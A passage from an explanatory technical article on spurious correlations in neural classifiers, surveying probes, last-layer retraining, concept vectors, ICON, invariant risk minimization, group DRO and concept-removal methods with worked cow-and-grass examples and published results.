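The researchers also tried naming the intended feature in the prompt, for example by telling the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and to ignore everything else. With fine-tuning, this moved most classifiers towards the named feature, including most of those that had favoured a competing feature. However, classifiers relied less on some of the strongest features when the prompt named them. The probe's answers barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage. On a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, naming the feature during fine-tuning worked even for lying. Hosseini and colleagues, by contrast, warned the model about the cue only after training.

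Two further results illustrate why a test needs both conflicting groups. When two features were almost equally strong, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every passage the same label, and such a classifier gets one conflicting group right and the other wrong. When the researchers added one of the conflicting groups to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, the classifier handled the remaining group correctly in only 69% of cases, and it usually failed when the other feature was much stronger.

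The ranking of features was fairly similar in four other models from three model families, with rank correlations of at least 0.98 for probes and 0.82 for fine-tuning. But the researchers have considerable doubts, partly because an AI system did most of the work under human direction and nobody reviewed the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, and put the chance that the overall account is right at around 80%. Their main concern is the generated passages, which they only spot-checked. If the language model wrote its false passages in a recognizably different style, for instance, some contests would involve more than the two named features. The pattern also held only partly when six features were correlated with the label instead of two, and natural text usually has many more.

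## How can one tell whether concepts are merged, separable or ignored?

A classifier that misses every cow on sand may represent only the grass, only the sum of cow and grass, or both values with a final layer that gives grass too much weight. The failure looks the same in all three cases, but a new final layer can correct it only in the third. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to examine the network's activations as well as its answers.

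### A procedure for the cow photographs

Suppose we have 1,000 new photographs, with 250 in each of the four groups. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a probe to detect cows from the representation, using photographs in which grass is equally common with and without cows.
2. Train one probe to detect grass among the photographs with cows, and another among those without.
3. Freeze the earlier layers, retrain only the final layer on balanced photographs, and measure worst-group accuracy.
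4. Make pairs of photographs that show the same animal on different backgrounds, and compare their activations.

The balance is essential because, on the original photographs, a cow probe would score 90% on a representation that contained only grass, and a grass probe would score 90% on one that contained only the cow. On the balanced photographs, both would score 50%, which is chance. The table gives the best possible results for each representation, again assuming that the earlier layers detect cow and grass without error.

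| What the representation contains | Cow probe, grass balanced | Grass probes, within each label | Worst group after retraining the final layer | Effect of changing only the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both values (separable) | 100% | 100% | 100% | A shift at right angles to the cow direction |
| Sum (merged) | 75% | 100% | 0% | A shift along the cow direction |
| Grass only (cow ignored) | 50% | 100% | 0% | A shift, but none when only the animal changes |
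| Cow only (grass ignored) | 100% | 50% | 100% | No shift |

Retraining the final layer doesn't help if the representation stores only the sum of shape and grass, because a cow on sand and an empty pasture both give 0 and the layer can't tell them apart. If the representation stores both values, retraining on balanced data can remove the reliance on grass. Grass is unrelated to the label in that data, so its best weight falls from 2.20, the log-odds in the original photographs, to ln(0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 0. If the shape reading is right only 88% of the time, retraining raises worst-group accuracy from 0% to 88%.

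Because the label here is "cow", a linear cow probe and a retrained final layer do the same calculation. We compare the probe with chance to see whether the representation contains information about the cow, but we compare the retrained layer with the original to see whether the original underused that information.

Real results will fall between these patterns. ResNet-50's representation has 2,048 numbers, so a linear probe trained on 200 photographs can usually fit any labels perfectly. The probe should therefore be judged only by its accuracy on photographs it wasn't trained on. Any edit to a photograph also changes the activations somewhat, so the shift from replacing a meadow with a beach should be compared with the shift from replacing it with another meadow.

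A linear probe can also fail on a representation that has kept the information about whether there is a cow. Suppose the representation contains two numbers, one for grass and one for whether the photograph is conflicting. Whether there is a cow is the exclusive-or of the two, so the best linear probe scores 75% on balanced photographs, the same as for the sum. A small nonlinear probe would score 100% on this representation but only 75% on the sum.

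### Retraining the final layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this remedy on standard data sets. They trained each network with ERM, discarded its final layer, and fitted a new one on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. They also penalized the weights to reduce the new layer's use of unnecessary features.

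| Data | Worst group, original | Worst group, retrained | Average, original | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI, pairs of sentences | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments, online comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell because it reflects the training proportions, under which the spurious cue is useful. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA is close to that of group DRO (91.4% and 88.9%), which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group and needs group labels for all the training data.

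The large gains mean that these representations already contained most of the information needed to recognize the birds and the hair colour. Another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues supports this without retraining. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on the same kind of image with the background replaced by plain grey.

| Training images that follow the usual pattern | Worst group, with backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
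|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without a single conflicting image recognized the birds well once the background was gone.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) then tested whether methods designed to resist spurious cues produce better representations. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ERM and 90.6% with group DRO. After each model's final layer was retrained, the accuracies were 91.1% and 90%, respectively. Across six data sets, no specialized method beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining, so their advantage came mostly from the final layer.

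They also trained probes for the spurious cue. For networks trained on unaltered Waterbirds images, the probe identified the background with 91.4% accuracy in its worst group. Probes could therefore read both bird and background in every combination of the two, which is the pattern of a separable representation.

Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet and fitted just a new final layer for Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% after full training on Waterbirds. For ConvNeXt Large, a larger network, the figures were 94% and 94.3%. Most of the ability to recognize these birds therefore came from earlier training on other photographs, in which birds and backgrounds were less confounded. This makes Waterbirds good evidence that the final layer was at fault, but weak evidence that ERM learns core features from confounded data.

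Kirichenko and colleagues provide better evidence on that point because they trained a small network from scratch. They used images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a harder picture. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a probe recovered the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the digit always matched, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%, but probes still recovered the harder feature if it was another digit or an item of clothing. They did much less well if it was a car or a truck. So a network can learn a feature but underuse it, or fail to learn it properly when a much simpler cue always matches the label.

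This failure is also possible in theory. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a two-layer network that learns the spurious feature rapidly while its weights on the core feature stay close to their random starting values. A new final layer would therefore have little learned signal from the core feature to use.

Retraining only the final layer also has limits in large networks. An ordinary ResNet-50 follows shape in 21.4% of its decisions on test images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Retraining its final layer on pictures with scrambled textures raised that share to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. Much of the information about shape was evidently either missing from the original representation or in a form that a linear layer couldn't use.

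### Mixed neurons in skin-lesion images

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) give the most detailed account of what remains after retraining, in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They applied the method to the skin-lesion photographs they also used in their pruning study. Only benign lesions in that collection have coloured patches, so they pasted patches onto some malignant images.

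| Group | Original network | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The lowest group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 77.7%, but the group with the lowest accuracy is now a different one, benign lesions without a patch. In the last two rows, malignant lesions scored about the same with and without patches before retraining, but 13 points higher with patches afterwards. This is suspicious because the images used for retraining also had pasted patches, so the new layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones and to treat the pasted ones as a sign of cancer.

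Le and colleagues then mapped which parts of the image activated individual neurons in the representation. Some neurons responded only to the lesion, and some only to the patch or the edges of the picture. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. Retraining set 96% of the final layer's weights to zero. This removed patch-only neurons but kept some of the mixed ones.

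A mixed neuron resembles the sum of a cow feature and a grass feature. The final layer can reduce the neuron's weight or cancel part of it with other neurons, but can't split it into the two features. The researchers show only a few example images and warn that such maps may be inaccurate, so the examples don't establish how common mixed neurons are. They do mean that one network can contain both merged and separate features, and that a good score after retraining doesn't rule out some merging.

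### When a probe reads the wrong concept

A probe can also use a correlated concept in place of the one researchers want to measure. It may do so because the correlated concept makes it more accurate, but Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the probe could read the right concept perfectly without the correlated one.

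Their proof concerns probes that maximize the margin, the distance between the dividing line and the nearest examples. Suppose the representation stores cow and grass as separate numbers, and that the cow number is larger when the animal is easier to see. In the probe's training data, the ordinary photographs are hard and the conflicting ones are easy:

| Photograph | Cow number | Grass number | Distance from the line, cow number only | Distance from the line, equal weights |
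|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Cow on sand | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Grass without a cow | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Sand without a cow | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |

A probe that used only the cow number would classify every photograph correctly with a margin of 1. Weighting cow and grass equally raises the margin to 1.41, the largest possible, so training produces that probe instead. For a photograph of a hard-to-see cow on sand, with numbers 1 and −1, its score is 0, which favors neither answer. We might then wrongly conclude that the network had merged the two concepts.

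Balancing the groups doesn't correct this example, since the margin depends only on the nearest photographs and not on how many there are. Holding the other concept fixed does. If every photograph in the probe's training set shows grass, the grass number is constant and can't help. Kumar and colleagues use this method to obtain a clean probe, and then score an ordinary one by how far it falls short on conflicting examples:

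spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy of the probe ÷ accuracy of the clean probe)|

If the ordinary probe is right on 60% of the conflicting examples and the clean probe is right on 80%, the score is 0.25. For the cow photographs, it would be safest to train one cow probe on the grass photographs and another on the sand photographs, just as the procedure already trains grass probes separately within each label.

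The same problem affects a popular test of whether a network uses a concept. Researchers delete the direction that a probe has found and see whether the network's accuracy falls. Kumar and colleagues tried this on text classifiers trained on data where the concept never varied, so using it would not have helped them. Repeated deletion still lowered their accuracy whenever the concept and the label were correlated in the probe's data, and on MultiNLI accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. The probe's direction included part of the information needed for the task, so deleting the direction removed that information too.

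Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested how strongly concepts can be correlated before probes get worse, using two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated about 382,000 sentences and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject. They repeated some of the sentences to vary how often positive sentiment and scientific subject matter occurred together. They then trained probes on the models' activations and measured how closely each probe's output followed the true label.

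The probes performed consistently until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.5, and then got worse. They still did better than sparse autoencoders up to a correlation of 0.9. Cow and grass have a correlation of 0.8 in the original photographs, above the point where the probes began to get worse. That threshold comes from simple artificial sentences with four concepts, so it may differ for photographs.

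One kind of autoencoder, which learns from the differences between the activations for two sentences whose concepts differ, kept its accuracy even at a correlation of 1. This result gives some support for comparing pairs of photographs as well.

### Beards and neckties

A concept activation vector is a direction in a network's activations that points from examples without a concept towards examples with it. Researchers obtain it from the weights of a linear probe or from the difference between the two sets' average activations. They can then move an image's activations along this direction and see how the network's output changes.

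Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found that correlated concepts get similar vectors. They measure the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In CelebA, beards and neckties both appear mainly on men, and using the necktie vector to add a necktie to a generated face could also add facial hair.

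A high cosine doesn't prove that the network has merged the concepts. Take the representation that stores cow and grass as separate values. Among the original photographs, those with cows average (1, 0.8), because 450 of the 500 show grass, and those without average (−1, −0.8). The cow vector therefore points along (1, 0.8). By the same calculation the grass vector points along (0.8, 1), and the cosine is

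(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1) ÷ (1² + 0.8²) = 1.6 ÷ 1.64 ≈ 0.98

The vectors are almost identical even though the two concepts are completely separate in the representation. With balanced photographs, the vectors would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine would be 0.

The overlap also produces false positives. Suppose the final layer uses only the cow value. Moving the activations along the grass vector (0.8, 1) raises the cow value by 0.8, which changes the output. The classifier then seems to use grass, even though it ignores it.

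Erogullari and colleagues correct the vectors by penalizing any pair that isn't perpendicular. In tests on CelebA and on artificial birds, the vectors became nearly perpendicular and still distinguished images with and without their concept almost as well. For the cow photographs, the closest perpendicular pair is the correct one, (1, 0) and (0, 1). But being perpendicular is only weak evidence that the vectors are correct, because a wide layer has room for many meaningless perpendicular directions. The researchers note that too strong a penalty would probably produce random directions.

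A feature can respond to one concept and still affect several. Mueller and colleagues found that most features in their sparse autoencoders responded to a single concept, but strengthening the best feature for one concept often changed others too in the model's final layer. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the effect on the intended concept averaged a quarter of the combined effect on the rest.

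### How ICON divides shared variance

Probes and concept activation vectors are fitted to one concept at a time, so information that concepts share can be attributed to each of them. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, August 2026) illustrates this problem with the beard and necktie and proposes analysing all the concepts together. The paper claims the two can't be told apart from the representation alone. The cow calculation suggests this claim is too strong, since the vectors can coincide when the representation is separable.

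ICON divides the variance of a layer's activations among a list of concepts and the outcome the network predicts. It finds the weighted combinations of concepts and of activations that vary together most strongly, subtracts what they account for, and repeats. Within each combination, it ranks the concepts from largest weight to smallest. ICON assigns the first concept all the variance it can explain, including any it shares with others, and each later concept only what it adds. The remaining variance is unexplained.

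If a representation contains only the cow, grass considered alone would appear to explain 0.8² = 64% of its variance. ICON ranks the cow first and attributes 100% of the variance to it, which leaves nothing for grass.

Rane and colleagues tested this on skin-cancer classifiers by adding an artificial microscope-lens border to some melanoma images. One classifier's training images had no such borders, so it couldn't have learned to use them. They examined it with sets of images in which the correlation between border and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the border less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers in every set, while a linear probe's figure reached as much as 12%. For classifiers trained with the border on up to 90% of melanomas, ICON's figure at the output rose to 43%.

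The early layers encoded the border in both kinds of classifier, because it was in the image. The border faded from the later layers of the classifier trained without borders, but remained up to the output in one trained with borders on 40% of melanomas. A probe on an early layer would therefore detect the border even in a network that ignores it.

In a brain-scan study, a network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance. For a second network, which estimated people's age, the probe ranked employment status as the most important concept after age itself, but ICON gave it almost no importance. A separate statistical test found no significant dependence on employment status once age and the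 other leading concepts were known.

ICON is less suited to recognizing a merged representation. If the representation is the sum of cow and grass, the two concepts have equal weights, and each explains 90% of the variance by itself. ICON would assign 90% to whichever concept it ranked first and 10% to the other, and tiny differences between samples would decide the order. Grass could therefore get a low figure even if the two concepts were completely merged, although checking the weights would show that they are equal.

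Like a linear probe, ICON misses concepts that a layer encodes nonlinearly, and it can't identify a concept missing from its list. In the skin-cancer classifiers, it left about 80% or more of the variance in every hidden layer unexplained. Rane and colleagues recommend following up any concept ICON flags with a direct test, such as measuring accuracy on data where that concept is no longer correlated with the outcome.

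## What does it take to learn invariance?

Suppose that all 500 cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and that the other 500 photographs all show empty sand. A cow detector and a grass detector would both score 100%, so nobody could tell from the images and labels which one the labellers meant. More photographs of the same two kinds wouldn't help, and neither would a larger or smaller network. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) notes the same limit for cats that always appear with beds.

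Images in which the animal and background point to different labels directly help a classifier separate the two. Differences between environments are also a clue that the background is unreliable, for example if the grass agrees with 80% of labels in one country and 90% in another. Group labels, which record the background of each image, let training give rare combinations of animal and background more weight, but only if the data contain some. Pairs of images that show the same cow on different backgrounds can replace missing combinations, as can prior knowledge, such as an outline of the animal in each image.

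One kind of conflicting image isn't always enough to teach invariance. If the training set has empty pastures but no cows on sand, the rule "a cow and grass together" from the two-by-two test still fits every image. If a network trained this way recognizes cows on sand, it does so because of some preference built into the method.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, uses environments. It looks for a representation Φ on which a single final layer w is the best possible one in every environment:

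minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w must also minimize Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in each environment e separately

Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ is the classifier that applies w to the representation.

To see how this exposes the grass cue, suppose that the shape reading is right 75% of the time in both countries, while grass matches the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Cows appear in half the photographs. The classifier computes its score by multiplying one of the two cues by a constant, and the loss is the squared difference between the score and the label, which is +1 or −1. The constant that minimizes the loss is then the correlation between the cue and the label.

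| Cue | Best multiple, first country | Best multiple, second country |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Shape | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Shape satisfies the constraint, but grass violates it because no multiple of grass is best in both countries. Pooling the photographs hides the violation, because the pooled data have one best multiple for grass, 0.7. With that multiple, grass has an average loss of 0.51, compared with 0.75 for shape, so ERM would choose grass.

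The constraint is hard to impose on a neural network, because checking it means solving a separate optimization problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty instead:

Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

Φ is now the score itself, and w is a single number that rescales it. A slope of zero means a slightly larger or smaller score wouldn't reduce the loss in that environment. For the pooled grass score, 0.7g, the slope is +0.14 in the first country and −0.14 in the second, so a smaller score would reduce the loss in the first and a larger one would reduce it in the second. When the score is half the shape reading, both slopes are zero. The penalty on grass is small, so λ must exceed about 12 for the shape score to have the lower total.

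Since the penalty applies to the score, it pushes the prediction towards invariance. The network's earlier layers may still record the grass.

The coloured digits from the earlier sections have the same structure as this example, with colour in place of grass and the pattern reversed in the test.

| Training method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
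| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM's training accuracy is 16.6 points lower than ERM's, as expected, because no classifier that ignores colour can exceed 75%. The grayscale network received no colour information but kept its full capacity for reading shapes, whereas shrinking the network would not have targeted colour specifically. IRM came within about six points of the grayscale result without anyone identifying colour as the cue, although it required a label for the environment each image came from.

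The invariance was only approximate. At very high and very low scores, the share of each label at a given score still differed between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect there were too few such images to estimate these shares well.

Two environments were enough for the digits, but Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments for linear prediction from d inputs through a representation that keeps r independent numbers. With ten inputs, that means more than 19 environments if the representation keeps one number and more than 7 if it keeps five. A narrower representation therefore requires more environments. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear networks.

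The environments also have to differ in how strongly cows are linked to grass. Splitting one collection at random gives two halves in which that link is nearly the same, so comparing them doesn't show which cue is stable.

### Classifiers that satisfy the constraint and still use grass

IRM can fail when the core feature determines the label exactly. In the earlier example, every score c + a·g with a between −1 and 1 classifies all the cow photographs correctly. Ahuja and colleagues point out that all these scores satisfy the IRM constraint, because no final layer can make fewer than zero errors. Even infinitely many environments wouldn't exclude them. The coloured digits avoided this problem because a quarter of their labels were wrong, so no classifier could reach zero error.

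The leftover weight on grass is harmful when backgrounds fall outside the range of the training data, like the bare desert described earlier. Ahuja and colleagues prove that both ERM and IRM can fail in this case. If the core features fall outside that range, no algorithm can guarantee success, because several dividing lines fit the training data equally well but classify the new cases differently.

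Adding an information bottleneck restores the guarantee in the case where only the backgrounds go out of range. The proof assumes that:

- the core features contain everything the image reveals about the label;
- a straight boundary with a gap on both sides separates the two labels, apart from random labelling errors;
- the cue is a linear function of the core features plus independent noise.

Under these conditions, using the cue adds information to the score without improving the predictions, so the bottleneck removes the cue and ERM with a bottleneck is enough. If the cue instead carries information about the label that the core features lack, as in the earlier exclusive-or example, the invariance constraint has to exclude it. The guarantee for this second case applies to linear regression. Only IRM with a bottleneck has a guarantee in both cases.

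In practice, Ahuja and colleagues add their variance penalty to the IRM penalty. The results for ERM and for compression alone appeared earlier, and the last two columns add IRM.

| Data | ERM | Compression alone | IRM | IRM with compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, exact labels | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured digits, a quarter of labels flipped | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
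| Camera-trap photographs | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| Objects from COCO | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The results on the digits match the theory well. Compression helped when the labels were exact, the IRM penalty helped when they were noisy, and the combination did well on both. On the two sets of photographs, the combination did worse than compression alone. It was also unreliable in a simulation of cows and camels on grass and sand. Its error rate was 0% with three environments but 43% with six, while compression alone had an error rate of 2%. The theoretical guarantee is about the best solution, which training may not find.

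Since then, IRM and its relatives have mostly had disappointing results in comparisons with ordinary training (ERM). *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) reports that no method for learning representations without spurious features had consistently beaten ERM. It cites a large comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports more broadly that no method for handling new conditions had shown a significant improvement over ERM.

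These findings cover many kinds of change between training and use, and a data set's environments may not expose the cue that matters. IRM has succeeded most clearly on data that researchers built so that the cue would vary. Most data sets lack suitable environments, and *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) warns that environments inferred by a clustering program may not match the real ones.

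### More weight for the rare groups

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that minimizing the error in the worst environment instead amounts to training on some weighted mixture of the environments. In any mixture of the two countries, grass matches the label at least 80% of the time, so it still predicts the label better than the shape reading, which matches 75% of the time.

Weighting the four groups separately allows a mixture in which grass agrees with only half of the labels. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which the study that introduced Waterbirds proposed, finds the weights during training:

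minimize over classifiers f: max over weights q of Σ₉ q₉ L₉(f)

L_g is the average loss in group g, and the weights q_g add up to 1. After each step, the procedure multiplies each weight q_g by exp(ηL_g), where η sets the speed, and rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. Suppose the cow classifier follows the grass rule, and its loss is 1 on the two conflicting groups and 0 on the others. Starting from equal weights, one update with η = 1 raises each conflicting group's weight from 25% to 37% and lowers each of the others to 13%. The grass rule now matches only 27% of the labels by weight, so the next training step moves the classifier away from it.

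Published worst-group accuracies for group DRO on Waterbirds vary widely. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) list 91.6% in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, while Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) list 78.6% in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. Training settings evidently affect the result a great deal, so beating a published group DRO figure by a few points is weak evidence that a method is better.

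Group DRO mainly changes the prediction. Park and colleagues plotted representations of Waterbirds images and found that images with the same label still separated by background after group DRO, though less than after ERM. This fits the earlier finding that ERM and group DRO perform about equally well once their final layers are retrained.

The method also needs a background label for every training image. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by which labels they need. Last-layer retraining and several others need background labels only for a smaller held-out set, and a few methods need none.

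A simpler way to use group labels is the subsampling described earlier, which would keep 50 cow photographs from each group and discard the other 800. Balanced data does not penalize a representation for recording grass, so balancing, too, reduces only the prediction's dependence on grass.

The choice of images within each group also matters. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compared small training subsets of Waterbirds. Randomly chosen images gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, and a subset with a larger share of conflicting images raised this to 63.7%. At that larger share, choosing easy images gave 64.0%, but choosing difficult ones gave 52.2%, which cancelled the benefit of the better balance.

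Wu and colleagues balance the cue by adding it to the other class. Their method sorts the images of each class into clusters, which serve as environments, and measures how strongly training on each environment would tie a concept such as "bed" to a class such as "cat". If the strength varies a lot between environments, the method treats the concept as spurious and blends pictures of beds into the dog images. The method needs no group labels, but it would miss a cue whose link to the label is equally strong in every cluster. It also targets the prediction, since it changes the training data but allows the network to still encode beds.

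### Penalties on the representation

Park and colleagues add a penalty that involves the representation directly. They compute the average representation of each group and then take two differences. The background difference, Δ_b, is between backgrounds within the same class, and the core difference, Δ_c, is between classes on the same background. If w is the final layer's weight vector for a class, the added loss is, in simplified form,

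λ₁ (w · Δ_b) ÷ ‖w‖ − λ₂ (w · Δ_c) ÷ ‖w‖

It rises when the final layer relies on the background difference and falls when that layer relies on the core difference. Park and colleagues combine it with the group DRO loss.

If the representation stores cow and grass as separate values, the background difference is (0, 2) and the core difference is (2, 0). The final layer can reduce the penalty by giving grass less weight. If the representation stores only their sum, both differences equal 2, and with equal λs the two terms cancel. The final layer then can't reduce the penalty, so training has to change the earlier layers.

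The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. The Waterbirds result is far above the figure Park and colleagues report for group DRO, but no better than the 91.6% that Yadav and colleagues list. A comparison within one experiment is more informative. On coloured digits with a 95% correlation between colour and label, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 72.8%.

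The method helped more when conflicting images were very rare. With a 99% correlation, its worst-group accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 38.7% for group DRO. When the researchers left one combination of label and colour out of training, the method scored 59.6%, group DRO 44.1% and ERM 9.7%. The method probably works in this case by measuring the effect of colour in a class that appears in both colours and assuming that colour has the same effect in the other class. A cow classifier could likewise learn the difference between grass and sand from empty scenes and apply it to cows.

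After this training, images of the same class of bird mixed together in the Waterbirds plot, regardless of background. That suggests a more invariant representation, but the penalty compares only group averages, and two groups with the same average can still differ in other ways.

Park and colleagues also tried the method without colour labels, using groups that a program had inferred. The inferred groups matched the true ones in over 95% of cases. The method's average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 68.2% for group DRO and 58.5% for IRM with inferred environments. The first two results varied by several points between runs, so the difference between them is uncertain.

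### The same bird on different backgrounds

Two methods from 2026 make the comparison image by image. Yadav and colleagues cut out the object in each training photograph and use an image generator to draw four new backgrounds around it. They then train the network to give two versions of the same object similar representations and different objects dissimilar ones. Finally, they train the whole network on the labels, first with equal group weights and then with group DRO.

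This approach reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds. When the researchers skipped the matching stage and used the edited pictures only as extra training images, accuracy fell to 89.6%, below their result for group DRO without edited pictures. The edits were therefore useful mainly as pairs. However, retraining only the final layer of an ordinary network reached 92.3% in the same comparison, just 0.2 points lower than the full approach. The gain was larger on MetaShift, another test with misleading contexts, at 81.7% against 72.8%.

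The matching stage is meant to produce an invariant representation, but the later training can change it. Good worst-group accuracy doesn't show how much of the invariance survives.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, start from the observation that CLIP represents a scene roughly as the sum of an object part and a background part. They paste one bird onto many random backgrounds and average the representations. The bird's part stays the same while the background parts average out to a constant, so the average serves as a target, or anchor, for that bird. They then retrain CLIP's image network until its representation of the bird on any background is close to the anchor.

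The cow example shows why the network itself has to change. Suppose the representation is c + g. Averaged over grass and sand, it is +1 with a cow and −1 without, so the anchors are distinct. But a cow on sand and an empty pasture are both represented as 0, so no later layer can map one to +1 and the other to −1. Retraining the earlier layers can separate them if the pixels contain the information needed to tell them apart and those layers have enough capacity to use it.

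After this training, Zaazou and Thomas froze the network and fitted a final layer on a version of Waterbirds with no conflicting images. Worst-group accuracy was above 90%, about the same as when 5% of the training images were conflicting. Retraining the final layer of an ordinary network fails here because there are no conflicting images to retrain it on. The pasted pictures supplied the missing information, and making them required knowing which pixels belonged to a bird. As few as 50 cut-out objects gave nearly the full benefit.

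The anchors also have to preserve what the network has already learned. When the researchers replaced them with two arbitrary targets, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on artificial images like those in training but could be as low as 11.7% on real photographs. The network had learned to ignore the pasted backgrounds but had lost much of its general ability to recognize objects.

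Of the methods so far, this one most directly makes the representation itself invariant, since the final layer never has to learn to ignore the background. The invariance is still approximate and covers the kinds of background the researchers pasted in.

### Removing the background from a finished network

Concept removal leaves the trained network unchanged but deletes one direction from its representation, the one a background probe uses. A new final layer then takes what remains as input.

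This is risky because cow and grass are correlated. On the original 1,000 photographs, the grass direction fitted from group averages is (0.8, 1), as calculated earlier, so it includes a large share of "cow". Deleting that direction from the pair of values leaves only the score c − 0.8g.

| Photograph | Score after removal |
|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.2 |
| Cow on sand | 1.8 |
| Grass without a cow | −1.8 |
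| Sand without a cow | −0.2 |

The signs are still right, but the score now depends on grass in the opposite way, and the common photographs score so close to zero that a little noise could flip their signs. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) observed this pattern on Waterbirds. After three standard removal methods, classifiers did much worse on the common combinations, such as landbirds on land, than on the rare ones.

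To fix this, they look for the background and bird directions together and require them to be at right angles. A direction counts as background only if it predicts the background better than it predicts the bird. On Waterbirds and CelebA, this preserved more accuracy than the other removal methods, especially when the correlation was strong. On a text data set, it did about as well as the best of the other methods, possibly because the language model had made the two concepts overlap. If a representation contains only the sum of cow and grass, both concepts lie along a single direction, so removing the grass also removes the cow.

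Removing background information was difficult even in a network that had never trained on Waterbirds. Darbinyan and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and had full information about where the bird was in each picture. They ranked the 2,048 numbers in the representation by how much each depended on the bird rather than the background, then kept only the highest-ranked. This helped only to a limited degree, because many of the numbers depended on both.

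| What the final layer used | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full representation | 60.2% |
| The 100 numbers most focused on the bird | 67.7% |
| The bird part, after a linear separation | 78.7% |
| The 20 main directions within the bird part | 81.7% |

For the last two rows, they trained a linear autoencoder to rewrite the representation as three parts, one for the bird, one for the background and one for everything else. They gave the four groups equal weight and penalized any dependence between the first two parts. The best result was close to the 82.9% reached by a final layer trained on images with balanced backgrounds.

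Darbinyan and colleagues call the original representation entangled, by which they mean that individual numbers in it mixed the two concepts. A linear step could largely undo the mixing, so the concepts were separable and had not merged in the sense of c + g. In DINOv2, another pretrained network, the linear separation helped, but discarding individual numbers didn't help at all.

Removal makes the remaining representation less sensitive to the background, so in principle it changes more than the prediction. But these methods delete only what a linear probe can find. In an artificial test by Holstege and colleagues, one standard method prevented linear classifiers from predicting the cue's label but left information about the underlying feature in the representation.

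### When the background is useful

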